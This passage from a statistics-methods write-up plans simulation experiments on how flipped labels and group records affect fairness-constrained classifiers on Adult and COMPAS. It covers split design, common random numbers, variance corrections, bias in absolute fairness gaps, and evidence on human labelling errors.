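*Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (2017), a medical statistics tutorial, recommends planning a simulation under five headings: aims, data-generating mechanisms, estimands (the quantities the study sets out to estimate), methods and performance measures. In its sample of 100 simulation studies from one journal, 13 of the 64 that estimated some quantity did not state which one. *Tidy simulation* (2025), a guide, uses the same checklist.

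Here the estimand is the change in the learner's true error, and in each of its true gaps, per unit of flip rate. Let E(ε_y, ε_a) be the learner's average error on new people, judged by their true labels, when the references come from data with those flip rates. The effect of label noise between 0 and 20% is then

[E(0.2, 0) − E(0, 0)] / 0.2.

If error rises from 15% to 17%, this equals 0.1, so each extra 1% of flipped labels adds 0.1 points of error.

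The range of flip rates needs stating because the effect may not be linear. FairSplit's demographic parity gap, for example, grew quickly up to a flip rate of 30% and hardly at all after that, so a single slope from 0 to 50% would be too shallow below 30% and too steep above it.

It also helps to store each gap with its sign, as the men's rate minus the women's. Averaging signed gaps lets chance differences in opposite directions cancel, whereas averaging absolute gaps makes an exactly fair classifier appear to have a small gap, however many times the experiment runs. For equalised odds, this means storing the signed TPR and FPR differences separately.

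### Outer and inner splits

As in the original experiment, each outer split sets aside a test half, and 50 inner splits of the training half produce the references. The outer splits show how much a result depends on which people are in the training and test halves. The inner splits show how much the references differ when the decision-maker draws on the same pool of people. Using 500 inner splits instead of 50 would measure those differences more precisely, but it would not show how the results change with a different training half.

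Most of the computing time should go to outer splits. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) changed one source of randomness at a time in several deep-learning tasks. Changing the data sample moved the results most, and changing the model's starting weights generally produced less than half as much variance. *TABFAIRGDT* (2025), which tests a generator of synthetic data on Adult and other datasets, found much more variation between splits than between repeated runs on one split, so it used one run per split. Shkabrii and colleagues changed the split, the starting weights and the order of the training data together in each run, which covers all three sources without extra runs.

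The inner classifiers make possible a test that the original experiment lacked. Each one can also classify everyone in the test half, which takes almost no time. If the learner trains on 40 of the 50 references, the share of the other ten classifiers that it beats on the test half estimates γ for references it was not trained on.

### Balancing the splits, and small groups in COMPAS

Splitting separately within each combination of group and label, known as stratifying, gives both halves the same mix of people. Dentcheva and Tian kept these proportions when they drew their samples. On Adult it makes little difference, since a purely random half contains about 835 high-earning women, give or take 20. COMPAS is much smaller, and an inner half has only 1,543 people:

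| People in COMPAS | Whole file | Average inner half |
|---|---|---|
| White, new arrest | 822 | 206 |
| White, no new arrest | 1,281 | 320 |
| Black, new arrest | 1,661 | 415 |
| Black, no new arrest | 1,514 | 379 |
| Other races | 894 | 224 |

In a random split, the number of white defendants with a new arrest typically varies by about 12 in either direction. Stratifying removes this variation, but the group still has only 206 people, so each one moves the white TPR by about half a point. If the experimenter then swaps 20% of the Black and white race records, the inner half lists about 248 people with a new arrest as white, and 83 of them are Black.

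Small groups also give the learner an advantage, making it look fairer than the references because it is scored on more people. Suppose the learner and the references are all exactly fair, with a TPR of 60% for both races. By chance alone, a reference has an average absolute TPR gap of about 3.3 points on the 1,543 people of an inner half. The learner's gap averages 2.4 points on the 3,086 people of the test half, because chance differences are smaller in a larger sample. Scoring the held-out references and the learner on the same test half removes this advantage.

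Finer groups make the problem worse. Shkabrii and colleagues divided COMPAS by sex and age, and young women made up 5% of 5,278 people, or about 264. An inner half would contain about 66 of them, perhaps 31 with a new arrest, so changing one decision would move their TPR by 3 points. Dentcheva and Tian point out that a ratio of 0.85 between groups' TPRs may indicate serious unfairness in a sample of 10,000 but be consistent with perfect fairness in a sample of 50.

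Stratifying should use the true labels and groups, so that the same people land in the same halves at every flip rate.

### Flip a copy and score on the original

The experimenter should split the data first, then flip labels and groups in a copy and keep the original records for scoring. If the flips came first and the splits then balanced the recorded labels, the test set would contain different people at each flip rate. Ceccon and colleagues also split before altering the data, and Sulaiman and Roy call a clean test set essential.

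To see what a noisy test set would do to the estimate, suppose that a learner trained on clean data has an error of 15% and a demographic parity gap at its limit of 5 points. With 20% of the training labels and groups flipped, its true error rises to 17%. Its true gap rises to 9.1 points, because the limit applies only to the recorded groups.

| Measure | Clean training data | 20% flipped, clean test set | 20% flipped, noisy test set |
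|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 15.0% | 17.0% | 30.2% |
| Demographic parity gap (points) | 5.0 | 9.1 | 5.0 |

On the noisy test set, error appears to rise by 15 points instead of 2, and the gap appears unchanged although it has nearly doubled.

A noisy test set still shows what an auditor with only the flawed record would have seen. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested their models on original, noisy and repaired test sets for this reason. For COMPAS, even the original labels are doubtful, and checking some by hand may be the only remedy. Wu and colleagues also tested on data whose labels people had corrected.

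The decision-maker should use only the flipped copy. If an inner classifier uses the group at decision time, as post-processing does, it should also receive the flipped group records for the test half. Scoring uses the true group records.

The subdominance learner can score decisions during training with either the true or the flipped records. The original experiment seems to have used the true ones, which tests only how the learner copes with bad references. A real organisation would have only the recorded values. Running the learner both ways with the same references separates the harm done by bad references from the harm done by bad scoring.

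A report should also define its noise rate exactly. In one setting, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues set each protected-group member's label to positive with a probability equal to the noise rate. A rate of 20% then changes a fifth of that group's negative labels and none of its positive ones, unlike a uniform 20% flip.

### Cross the two kinds of noise

Five label noise rates (ε_y) and five group noise rates (ε_a), each set to 0, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%, make 25 combinations, or cells. The cells with ε_a = 0 isolate the effect of wrong labels, and those with ε_y = 0 isolate the effect of wrong groups. The cells where the two rates are equal repeat the original design.

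The remaining cells show whether the effects add up. For error at a flip rate of 20%, the interaction is

E(0.2, 0.2) − E(0.2, 0) − E(0, 0.2) + E(0, 0),

which is zero if the harm from both errors together equals the sum of the separate harms.

Interactions between biases in the training data can be large. On Adult, Ceccon and colleagues found that removing all women from the training data and hiding 20% of high-earning women each raised the equal opportunity gap from 8 to 21 points. Doing both gave a gap of about 20 points, compared with about 34 if the effects had added up, so removing the women did no further harm once their labels were biased.

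An experiment that varies one error at a time cannot detect an interaction between errors. The 2017 tutorial therefore recommends crossing the factors and says that, if no interaction appears, the report can show each factor's effect separately.

### One random number per record

For each outer split, the experimenter draws two random numbers between 0 and 1 for every person, u for the label and v for the group. In each cell, the label flips if u is below ε_y, and the group flips if v is below ε_a. A person with u = 0.07 therefore has a correct label at a flip rate of 5% and a wrong one at 10%, 20% and 30%. One-sided or group-dependent noise can use the same numbers with a different threshold for each group and label.

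If the labels flipped at a rate of 10% stay flipped at 20%, raising the rate changes only another 10% of the labels. If the experimenter drew new flips for each rate, the two versions of the training data would differ in 26% of their labels, and most of that difference would not come from the change in rate.

The benefit follows from the formula for the variance of a difference between two results X and Y:

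var(X − Y) = var(X) + var(Y) − 2 cov(X, Y).

If two results each have a standard deviation of 1 point and are uncorrelated, the variance of their difference is 2. If matched draws give them a correlation of 0.9, the variance falls to 0.2, and the experiment needs a tenth as many outer splits for the same precision.

Reusing one random seed may not be enough to get this correlation. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, studied disease simulations in which each simulated person makes many random decisions. If two runs share a seed and one uses a random number that the other does not, every later number serves a different purpose in the two runs. They gave each kind of decision its own stream of random numbers and each person a fixed place in it. Some of their comparisons then needed less than a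 tenth as many runs. In this experiment, the splits, label flips, group flips and training should each have a separate stream.

*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) finds that pairing reduces variance when the paired results are positively correlated and makes no difference when the results are uncorrelated. Its evidence comes from a single economic simulator. By the formula above, pairing would increase variance if the correlation were negative, but a negative correlation seems unlikely when two runs share most of their data.

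The numbers u and v should be drawn once for each outer split and kept the same across its 50 inner splits. Each person appears in the training part of about 25 inner splits, and with u and v fixed, a wrong label stays wrong in all of them, like an error in a real file. If labels were flipped anew at a rate of 20% for each inner split, only about one person in 2,700 would have a wrong label in most of their 25 or so splits, so the errors would largely cancel across the references.

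### Baselines and controls

Every method should train on the same outer splits and the same flips, so that no method does better because its data was easier. Five comparisons help interpret the learner's results.

The cell with both noise rates at zero measures how the learner performs on clean records, and it is the baseline for every other cell.

*An unconstrained classifier* shows what accuracy is possible when fairness is ignored. It also checks the code, because a classifier that does not use the group column must give identical results at every ε_a. If its results change, the group has leaked into training or the runs are not using the same random numbers.

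*Shuffled groups.* The experimenter randomly reassigns the group records in the training half, which keeps the group sizes but removes all information about group membership. Flipping half of the records also removes this information, but it makes the recorded groups equal in size. When Shkabrii and colleagues shuffled the gender records of their face photographs, FairSplit's demographic parity gap was 53.4 points, against 52.8 for a network with no fairness training, so its benefit had come from the group records. The AUC method of Wu and colleagues would probably have failed this control, since it did as well at a 50% flip rate as at 10%.

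*Refusing everyone.* This costs nothing to compute, and it exposes methods that buy fairness by approving almost nobody.

The experiment should report each reference's own error and gaps, measured against true records. Another baseline is the method that produced the references, trained on the whole training half. It is trained on twice as many people as each reference was, so its scores should be reported separately from theirs.

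The share of references that a learner beats can rise because the learner improves or because the references get worse, as they did in the original experiment. Each table should therefore show the learner's error and gaps, the references' average error and gaps, and the share beaten.

A further comparison separates the two reasons and takes almost no extra work. The analyst scores the learner from each noisy cell against the references from the clean cell of the same outer split. If the learner beats as many clean references as before but more noisy ones, the references have got worse and the learner has not improved.

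### Choosing settings on noisy data

Most methods have settings that the experimenter must choose, such as the step size η and the penalty λ in subdominance minimisation. The experimenter should choose them using data with the same flips as the training data, because a real analyst would have nothing better. In the example above, an analyst with clean validation data would see a gap of 9.1 points and tighten the limit until the gap fell to 5. With noisy validation data, the analyst would see a gap of 5 points already and leave the limit unchanged. Tuning on clean data therefore hides part of the harm that the experiment is meant to measure. Ceccon and colleagues added errors to both the training and validation data.

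The test half must play no part in choosing a method's settings. Dentcheva and Tian tried several settings for each baseline and reported the best one, while their own method used fixed settings. This favours the baselines if the best setting was chosen using the test results.

Bouthillier and colleagues found that the search for settings adds about as much variation as the starting weights do. Ideally, the experimenter would repeat the search 750 times, once for every outer split in every cell. Bouthillier and colleagues also found that tuning only once takes about one fiftieth of the computing time, and that the resulting estimate gets closer to the ideal when every other source of randomness is varied. A workable compromise is to tune once per cell on an extra outer split used for nothing else, and to say so in the report.

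### The procedure in full

```
for each noise cell: choose settings on one extra outer split, using flipped records

for each outer split s = 1 to 30:
    split everyone into a training half and a test half,
        balanced by true group and true label
    give each person two random numbers, u and v
    draw 50 inner splits of the training half, balanced in the same way

    for each cell (ε_y, ε_a) of the 5 × 5 grid:
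        copy the records
        in the copy, flip the label if u < ε_y and the group if v < ε_a
        for each inner split j = 1 to 50:
            train the fair classifier on part 1 of the copy
            reference j = its decisions about part 2
            also save its decisions about the test half
        train the learner on references 1 to 40,
            once scoring with the copy and once with the true records
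        train the baselines on the whole training half of the copy
        save all decisions about the test half

    repeat the cell (0, 0) with the group records shuffled

score all saved decisions against the true labels and groups
```

Saving the decisions as well as the scores lets an analyst add a fairness measure later without retraining. The 2017 tutorial also recommends storing the state of the random number generator at the start of each repetition, so that an analyst can reproduce and examine a strange result.

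### What it costs and what to cut

The grid needs 30 × 25 × 50 = 37,500 demonstration fits, each of which trains the fair classifier that produces the references. The shuffled control adds another 1,500 fits. The learner trains 1,500 times in the grid, counting both ways of scoring, and each run may take much longer than a demonstration fit because it scores 40 references at every step. It is worth timing a few runs of each kind first.

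Post-processing may need fewer fits, because group flips do not affect the underlying classifier if it ignores the group column. The five cells with the same label-flip rate can then share one trained classifier per inner split, which leaves 7,500 full fits and a quick adjustment for each cell. Methods that apply their fairness constraint during training still need a separate fit for each cell.

The table assumes 20 seconds per fit on a single processor core. The work divides easily among many cores.

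| Design (outer × cells × inner) | Demonstration fits | Time | What the cut loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 × 25 × 50 | 37,500 | 8.7 days | Nothing |
| 30 × 25 × 20 | 15,000 | 3.5 days | Detail about how the references vary |
| 30 × 9 × 50 | 13,500 | 3.1 days | Detail about the shape of the noise effect |
| 30 × 9 × 20 | 5,400 | 1.3 days | Both of the above |
| 10 × 25 × 50 | 12,500 | 2.9 days | Two thirds of the outer splits |

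Inner splits are the first thing to cut, because references from the same training half share most of their information. With 20 references, the learner could train on 16 and keep four for testing. One outer split then gives only a very coarse estimate of the share of references the learner beats, but 30 outer splits give 120 comparisons. Using fewer references also weakens the support-vector bound. Running a few cells with all 50 references would show whether the learner does worse with fewer.

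The grid can be cut next, to three rates for each kind of noise (0, 10% and 30%), which leaves nine cells and still reveals interactions. The tutorial describes another option, in which the experimenter varies one factor at a time, uses the results to predict the cell where both rates are highest, and runs that cell to check the prediction. This takes ten cells with the five rates used here. If the prediction fails, the experimenter has to run more of the grid.

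The number of outer splits should be the last thing to reduce. Cutting it from 30 to 10 saves about as much time as cutting the grid to nine cells, but makes every estimate in the experiment less certain.

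## How many repetitions are needed, and how should the results be analysed?

Thirty outer splits give 30 values of each score in each noise cell. How many splits are enough depends on why those values differ, and on whether the analyst wants to describe the Adult file or the population it came from.

### Where the variation comes from

Four things change between repetitions: the people in the test half, the people in the training half, the flips, and the random choices inside training, such as starting weights or data order. An analyst can measure the effect of each by changing it alone.

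| Source | What to change | What to hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| People in the test half | Resample the saved test decisions | The trained classifier |
| People in the training half | Resample the training half and retrain | The test half and the training seed |
| Flips | Draw new random numbers u and v and retrain | The split and the training seed |
| Training randomness | Change the training seed and retrain | The split and the flips |

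Resampling here means the bootstrap, which draws a new set of the same size from the same people with replacement, so some people appear more than once and others not at all.

Suppose that at a 20% flip rate the men's TPR minus the women's has a standard deviation of 2.0 points when everything changes between repetitions, 0.8 when only the flips change and 0.5 when only the training seed changes. If the sources act independently, their variances add. Of the total variance of 4.0, the flips contribute 0.64 and the seed 0.25, and the choice of people accounts for the remaining 3.11, or 78%. Averaging ten training seeds per split would multiply training time by ten and remove about 6% of the variance.

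### Fairness scores swing more than accuracy

A TPR gap is measured less precisely than accuracy because it uses only the positives in the test half, and the group with fewer positives limits its precision. On Adult, where a test half has 22,611 people, a measured error rate of 17% has a standard error (the typical chance deviation of a measured value from the true one) of 0.25 points. If the TPR is 60% for both sexes, the standard error of the gap is 1.8 points, because only about 835 of those people are high-earning women.

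Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018), in *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, ran each of their algorithms on the same ten random splits of five datasets, with two thirds of the people used for training. The fairness of a single algorithm varied a great deal from split to split. On Adult, the method with perhaps the best balance of accuracy and fairness for sex also had a large standard deviation in its fairness score. They recommend reporting results over several splits. *FairPrep* (2019) reports failing to reproduce these results directly, but its own experiments with default settings varied by a similar amount. Friedler and colleagues had not tuned their baseline models either, so poorly fitted models may account for some of the variation.

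Results also vary when only the division of the data changes. Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty in Fairness Assessment*, ran 10,000 different 10-fold cross-validations on the same 1,000 people in the German credit data, with age as the group attribute. Each cross-validation splits the data into ten parts and tests on each part in turn, after training on the other nine. Although each point in their plot was an average over ten folds, the scores still varied, and equal opportunity varied more than accuracy.

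In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) held the split fixed and trained small neural networks on ACSIncome 50 times under each of three conditions: changing both the starting weights and the order of the data, only the weights, or only the order. Their fairness measure, the average of the TPR and FPR gaps, varied about as much when only the order changed as when both did, and much less when only the weights changed. The F1 score, which combines the TPR with the share of true positives among positive decisions, varied far less than the fairness measure.

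Ganesh and colleagues trace the swings to under-represented groups, whose predictions change most as training continues. Fairness shifted noticeably even from one epoch (one pass through the data) to the next, so they propose saving computation by using the variation across the epochs of a single run instead of the variation across many runs. This estimates only the variation from training randomness, not the variation from a different split or a new set of flips.

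*Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023) used ten splits and trained 101 models on bootstrap resamples of each training set. For logistic regression on COMPAS, they report a gap in false positive rates of 2.1 points with a standard deviation of 1.8. For random forests on Adult, the gap in false negative rates was 6.3 points with a standard deviation of 0.3. They conclude that most benchmarks are close to fair before anyone applies a fairness method, though Adult is one of two exceptions. They also conclude that choosing among a few models is unreliable.

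The warning about few models is sound, but the conclusion about fairness needs care, because the published rates seem to be shares of each whole group. On Adult, the forests had an overall error of 17% and false negative rates of 11.6% for men and 5.3% for women. If the false negative rates were shares of the high earners, the forests would have missed only about a tenth of high earners and approved about 19% of low earners, which would be odd for an ordinary forest. If they are shares of all men and all women, dividing by each group's share of high earners gives miss rates of about 37% for men and 47% for women. Women then do about 10 points worse than men instead of 6 points better. The same conversion raises the COMPAS gap from 2 points to about 8.

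Cooper and colleagues also show that a small average gap can hide arbitrary decisions about individuals. Their measure, self-consistency, is the probability that two models trained on different resamples agree about a person. With B models, of which B₀ answer no and B₁ answer yes, the estimate is

1 − 2B₀B₁ / [B(B − 1)].

If 83 of 101 models agree about someone, the probability that two randomly chosen models agree about that person is 0.70. For random forests on COMPAS, this probability was below 0.7 for about half of the test cases and close to 0.5, the value for a coin toss, for nearly a quarter. If an experiment saves every decision, the same measure can be calculated without training more models, since each person appears in about 15 of 30 test halves.

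### Why repeated splits are not independent

The average of J independent results has a standard error of s/√J, where s is the standard deviation of the results. Results from repeated splits of one file are not independent, because two random halves of a file have about half their people in common. The classifiers trained in two repetitions are therefore similar, and they are tested on many of the same people. If the file contains unusually many hard cases, they appear in every repetition.

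If any two results have correlation ρ and each has variance σ², their average has variance

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/J].

The analyst does not see all of σ². Whatever the splits share moves every result in the same direction, so the variance between splits, s², estimates only σ²(1 − ρ). Rewriting the formula in terms of s² gives

variance of the average = s² × [1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ)].

Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, approximated ρ by the share of people in the test set, n_test/(n_train + n_test). The formula then becomes

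variance of the average = s² × [1/J + n_test/n_train].

The naive formula includes only the 1/J term. For 50 half-and-half splits, the bracketed factor is 1/50 + 1 = 1.02 instead of 0.02, so the corrected standard error is √51, or about 7.1, times the naive one.

We can check this on the Adult dataset. With an error of 17%, a test on all 45,222 people would have a sampling error of 0.177 points. If the classifier hardly changes between splits, the scores on random test halves also have a standard deviation of about 0.177 points around the average for the whole file. Fifty splits then give a naive standard error of 0.025 points, which is what a test on more than two million people would give. The corrected standard error is 0.178 points, almost the same as the sampling error for the whole file.

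More splits cannot push the standard error below that floor, which only more data can lower. A smaller test set does not lower it, because scores on fewer people vary more, and this cancels the gain from a lower n_test/n_train.

The correction is an approximation, and Barrainkua and colleagues note that it works well for models that are simple relative to the amount of training data or that change little when the data change. It also treats every method as equally stable. Stability differed between methods in their 10,000 runs, so they estimate a separate ρ for each method by comparing its variance with that of a reference method. They then add up the confusion matrices of the K folds and divide the counts by 1 + (K − 1)ρ. With ten folds and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, and the 1,000 people in the German data count as about 526. Drawing plausible true rates from these reduced counts gives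 an interval for any gap.

In a noise experiment, the correction is conservative. Each outer split has its own flips and training seed, so their effects average out across splits, but the formula treats all of s² as if it came from splits sharing the same people.

### Two questions with different standard errors

The naive standard error is appropriate when the goal is only to estimate the average score over all half-and-half splits of this file. Someone who repeats the experiment on the same 45,222 people with new random splits should get an average within about two naive standard errors of that true average. The corrected standard error estimates how far the result would move with another 45,222 people from the same population.

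The claim "On Adult, flipping 20% of labels widens this learner's TPR gap by 2 points" describes the Adult dataset itself. A claim such as "This method withstands label noise better than that one" is usually about new data, so it needs the corrected error. A report can give both kinds of claim as long as it labels them.

Neither figure reflects a flaw that affects the whole dataset. *Whence Is A Model Fair?* (2025) points out that a random split carries the training data's imbalances into the test data, so the reported fairness can be inaccurate. It proposes choosing the test data by propensity score matching, which pairs similar people from different groups.

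With 30 outer splits and ten held-out references in each, the analyst should reduce each split to a single number, such as the share of its held-out references that the learner beats, and analyse those 30 numbers. References from the same training half are not independent, so treating all 300 comparisons as independent would make the interval far too narrow.

### Why absolute gaps come out too large

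Chance errors cancel in an average of signed gaps but not in an average of absolute gaps. If the true gap is zero and the measured gap has standard error SE, the average absolute gap is √(2/π) × SE, or about 0.8 SE.

With the standard error of 1.8 points from the Adult example, an exactly fair classifier shows an average absolute TPR gap of 1.5 points. The gap is much larger for smaller groups. American Indian and Eskimo people make up 0.9% of Adult, or about 130 people in the 30% test set used in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022). If one in eight earns over $50,000, the group's TPR depends on about 16 people. At a TPR of 60%, the standard error is 12 points, and the group's average absolute gap from a large group with the same true TPR is almost 10 points.

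The bias shrinks as the true gap grows. With a standard error of 3 points, the average absolute gap is 2.4 when the true gap is 0, 3.5 when it is 3, and 6.05 when it is 6. This can distort a noise experiment, because flips that only make a learner less stable will raise its average absolute gap even if they favour neither group. Equalised odds is more prone to this bias because it takes the larger of two absolute differences. If both true differences are zero and their estimates are independent with equal standard errors, the average is 1.13 standard errors.

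Lum and colleagues proved that several common summaries of group differences are biased upward, using Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of an absolute value is at least as large as the absolute value of the average. In simulations, all six summaries they examined came out too high. They correct the variance of the groups' scores by subtracting the average squared standard error. For 100 groups of 50 people, each with a true accuracy of 80%, the observed variance averages 0.0032, equivalent to a standard deviation of 5.7 points, and the correction brings that average to its true value of zero.

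For two groups, this means subtracting the squared standard error from the squared gap. If the measured gap is 5 points and the standard error is 1.8, the corrected gap is √(25 − 3.2) = 4.7. If the measured gap is 1.5 points, the difference is negative, and Lum and colleagues set it to zero.

Bootstrap intervals need a further correction. A resample carries the chance error of the original sample plus its own, so the amount to subtract nearly doubles. Lum and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets in which all groups truly had the same accuracy, and neither ordinary 95% intervals nor intervals with the single correction ever contained the true value. The doubly corrected intervals contained it at least 93% of the time in all four scenarios. On the Adult dataset, the ordinary intervals indicated clear differences in TPR between racial groups and between age groups, while the doubly corrected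 ones included zero.

With two groups, averaging the signed gaps before taking the absolute value removes most of the bias. Some remains because the average still has a standard error.

### Paired differences and the noise curve

Because the cells of an outer split are matched, the analyst should subtract the clean result from the noisy one within each split and then average the differences. The test statistic is this average divided by its standard error, with J − 1 degrees of freedom. The *PairedCorrectedTTester* class in Weka, a machine-learning toolkit, runs a corrected version of this test that uses Nadeau and Bengio's variance.

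This invented example uses 30 half-and-half splits. The outcome is the change in the signed TPR gap, in points, from the clean cell of the same split.

| Label flip rate | Average change | Standard deviation between splits | 95% interval, this file | 95% interval, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.0 to 0.6 | −1.2 to 1.8 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 to 1.2 | −1.3 to 2.9 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 to 2.6 | −1.1 to 5.1 |
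| 30% | 4.5 | 2.0 | 3.8 to 5.2 | 0.3 to 8.7 |

On this file, flips clearly widen the gap at rates of 10% and above. For new data, the interval excludes zero only at the 30% rate.

The confidence level of these intervals applies to each one separately. For a claim about the whole curve, such as "the gap widens at every flip rate", each of the four intervals should have a confidence level of 98.75%, which makes them about 30% wider. The chance that at least one of them misses its true value is then at most 5%.

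To estimate a slope, the analyst fits a line to the five points of each split and analyses the resulting 30 slopes. Fitting one line to all 150 points would wrongly treat them as independent, because the points within a split share the same people and flips. The same approach can test whether the slope changes. In the table, the gap widens by 0.08 points for each extra percentage point of flips up to a rate of 10%, and by 0.185 points after that. Subtracting one slope from the other within each split gives 30 differences, which can be used to test whether the change is larger than chance.

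### The median p-value

Some questions need a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a learner is both more accurate and fairer than the existing method. An analyst who tests this on one random split may get a favourable split by chance, or may keep splitting until one gives a significant result. If ten splits were independent and the learner were no better, the chance of at least one p-value below 5% could reach 40%. Overlap between the splits changes the exact figure, but the analyst may still be tempted to keep splitting.

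*Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (Auerbach, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents a procedure for testing whether an existing algorithm can be made both fairer and more accurate. This matters under US disparate impact law, where one question is whether a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same legitimate interest. The analyst splits the data into training and test parts, which are halves in the paper's application, and uses the training part to find a candidate algorithm. The analyst then uses the test part to test whether the candidate is more accurate for each of the two groups and has a smaller gap between them. The candidate must pass all three tests. The analyst repeats this over many splits, takes the median of the p-values, and claims an improvement at the 5% level only if the median is below 2.5%.

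Halving the threshold accounts for the unknown dependence between splits. If there is no improvement, each split's p-value falls below 2.5% at most 2.5% of the time, so on average at most 2.5% of the p-values fall below 2.5%. The median can fall below 2.5% only if at least half of the p-values do, which can happen at most 5% of the time, however strongly the splits depend on one another.

Auerbach and colleagues also prove that combining p-values from several splits leaves less room for manipulation than reporting a single split. They applied the test to a hospital algorithm that selects patients for extra care and found that large improvements in fairness were possible without losing accuracy, but they could not establish that accuracy could be improved without losing fairness.

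The test suits a superhuman claim because it requires an improvement on every measure at once. It assumes a fixed existing algorithm, but the Superhuman Fairness references come from a method retrained on every inner split. An analyst could train that method once on separate data and use the result as the fixed algorithm. The median p-value needs no estimate of ρ, unlike the corrected standard error, but it gives no interval for the size of the improvement.

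### Choosing the number from a pilot

A pilot of about ten outer splits, run only in the clean cell and the cell of most interest, provides the standard deviation s of the paired difference. If s is 1.5 points, as in the 20% row above, the 95% intervals extend this far on either side of the average:

| Outer splits J | This file (points) | New data (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 3.6 |
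| 30 | 0.6 | 3.1 |
| 50 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 2.9 |

For a claim about the file, a 95% confidence interval with half-width w needs roughly (2s/w)² splits, where s is the standard deviation of the result across splits. With s = 1.5 and w = 0.5, that is 36 splits, or 37 with the exact t-value. Halving the width takes four times as many splits.

A standard deviation estimated from ten splits is uncertain, and if the pilot underestimates it, the study will have too few repetitions. It is safer to multiply the pilot's standard deviation by 1.29, which gives the upper limit of a one-sided 80% confidence interval. This raises s to 1.94 and the number of splits from 37 to about 60. The pilot splits can count towards the total if the analyst chose that total from the standard deviation and did not stop when the effect looked significant.

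The least stable measure that the report relies on should determine the number of repetitions. A few splits might be enough to estimate error, but a TPR gap that depends on 835 women, or on 200 white defendants in COMPAS, needs many more.

For a claim about new data, going from 30 splits to 1,000 narrows the interval by only about 6%. Computing time beyond the first 30 splits is better used on records from different people. Ten states from ACSIncome, for example, give ten results with no people in common. The ordinary standard error is correct across those results, and their spread also shows how much the effect of flipped labels differs between populations.

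## How well do random flips stand in for human error?

The experiments so far flip labels at random. This assumes that each person's error is independent of everyone else's and unrelated to anything in that person's record. Uniform flips also assume that men's and women's labels are equally likely to be wrong. Real judgements violate all of these assumptions to some degree, though most of the evidence comes from property prices, photographs and exam results, not from loans or bail.

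### How much decision-makers disagree

Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *(De)Noise*, asked 643 people recruited online to estimate the prices of the same 30 New York apartments. The researchers measured inconsistency as the distance between one person's estimate and the average estimate for that apartment. Each respondent then reviewed their answers under one of five procedures. The table shows how far the average estimate moved.

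| Review procedure | Closer to the group's average by | Closer to the listing price by |
|---|---|---|
| One by one, no help | $2,271 | $7,564 |
| Random pairs of apartments | −$7,773 | $422 |
| One by one, with a model's price estimate | $122,188 | $104,863 |
| Pairs that the respondent had ranked differently from most people | $26,486 | $33,132 |
| The same kind of pairs, plus a note of the majority's ranking | $26,314 | $28,054 |

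A second look alone produced no statistically significant gain in either of the first two procedures. The model's advice helped most, but it can also replace people's separate errors with shared ones. The model missed the listing price by $143,200 on average in its own test, and people who all follow it will agree with one another while repeating its errors.

People also disagree with their own earlier judgments. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues cite research in which pathologists assessed the same biopsy samples twice, and the two sets of assessments had a correlation of only 0.61. Random flips are a reasonable model of lapses like these but a poor model of a reviewer who is strict with everyone, since nearly all of that reviewer's errors go in one direction.

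### Errors that everyone shares

Measuring disagreement between reviewers doesn't detect an error that they all make. If every respondent had guessed $200,000 too low, the inconsistency measure would not have changed. The respondents did tend to underestimate prices.

Averaging does not remove such an error either. If reviewers share an error of size S on a case, and their individual errors have a standard deviation of σ, the average of R reviewers has an expected squared error of

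S² + σ²/R.

If reviewers share an error of 10 points and each also has an individual error of 20, one reviewer is typically off by 22 points, the average of ten reviewers by 12, and the average of a hundred by just over 10.

In one set of labeled photographs, people made the same mistakes more often than independent random errors would predict. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, paid online workers to label the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, which are small pictures in ten classes with known correct labels. Each image received three labels, with error rates of 17.2%, 18.1% and 17.6% across the three sets. A majority vote was still wrong for 9.0% of the images. Independent errors at the same rate on every image would have made it wrong for at most 8.3%, and for about 6% if the wrong answers were spread evenly over the other classes. The published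 rates imply that all three workers chose the same wrong label for about 240 images, whereas independent, evenly spread errors would have produced three or four such cases.

The errors also depended on what the image showed. Wei and colleagues divided the images of each class into five clusters of similar images and found that the rates of each wrong label differed between clusters far more than chance would explain. Workers also confused particular classes, mixing up trucks and cars in 25% to 30% of cases.

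Similar errors occur in data that fairness researchers use. In the CelebA photographs, whether a label for "mouth slightly open" is wrong depends partly on whether the person is smiling or has high cheekbones and whether the picture is blurry. Adriaensen and colleagues found that correcting for all three attributes worked better than correcting for any one of them.

### Whether the difference matters

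Wei and colleagues trained the same neural network on human labels and on artificial labels with the same confusion rates between classes, except that the artificial errors did not depend on the individual image. They tested both versions on clean labels. Positive numbers in this table mean that the artificial noise did less damage than the human errors.

| Training method | Accuracy gap on CIFAR-10 (points) | Accuracy gap on CIFAR-100 (points) |
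|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 4.4 to 9.0 | 1.2 |
| Loss correction with a matrix of flip rates | 4.3 to 7.1 | −0.1 |
| Peer loss | 1.9 to 4.7 | −0.9 |
| DivideMix, which trains on suspect images without their labels | 0.0 to 0.4 | 0.7 |
| ELR, which discourages memorising wrong labels | −1.6 to −0.5 | 1.1 |

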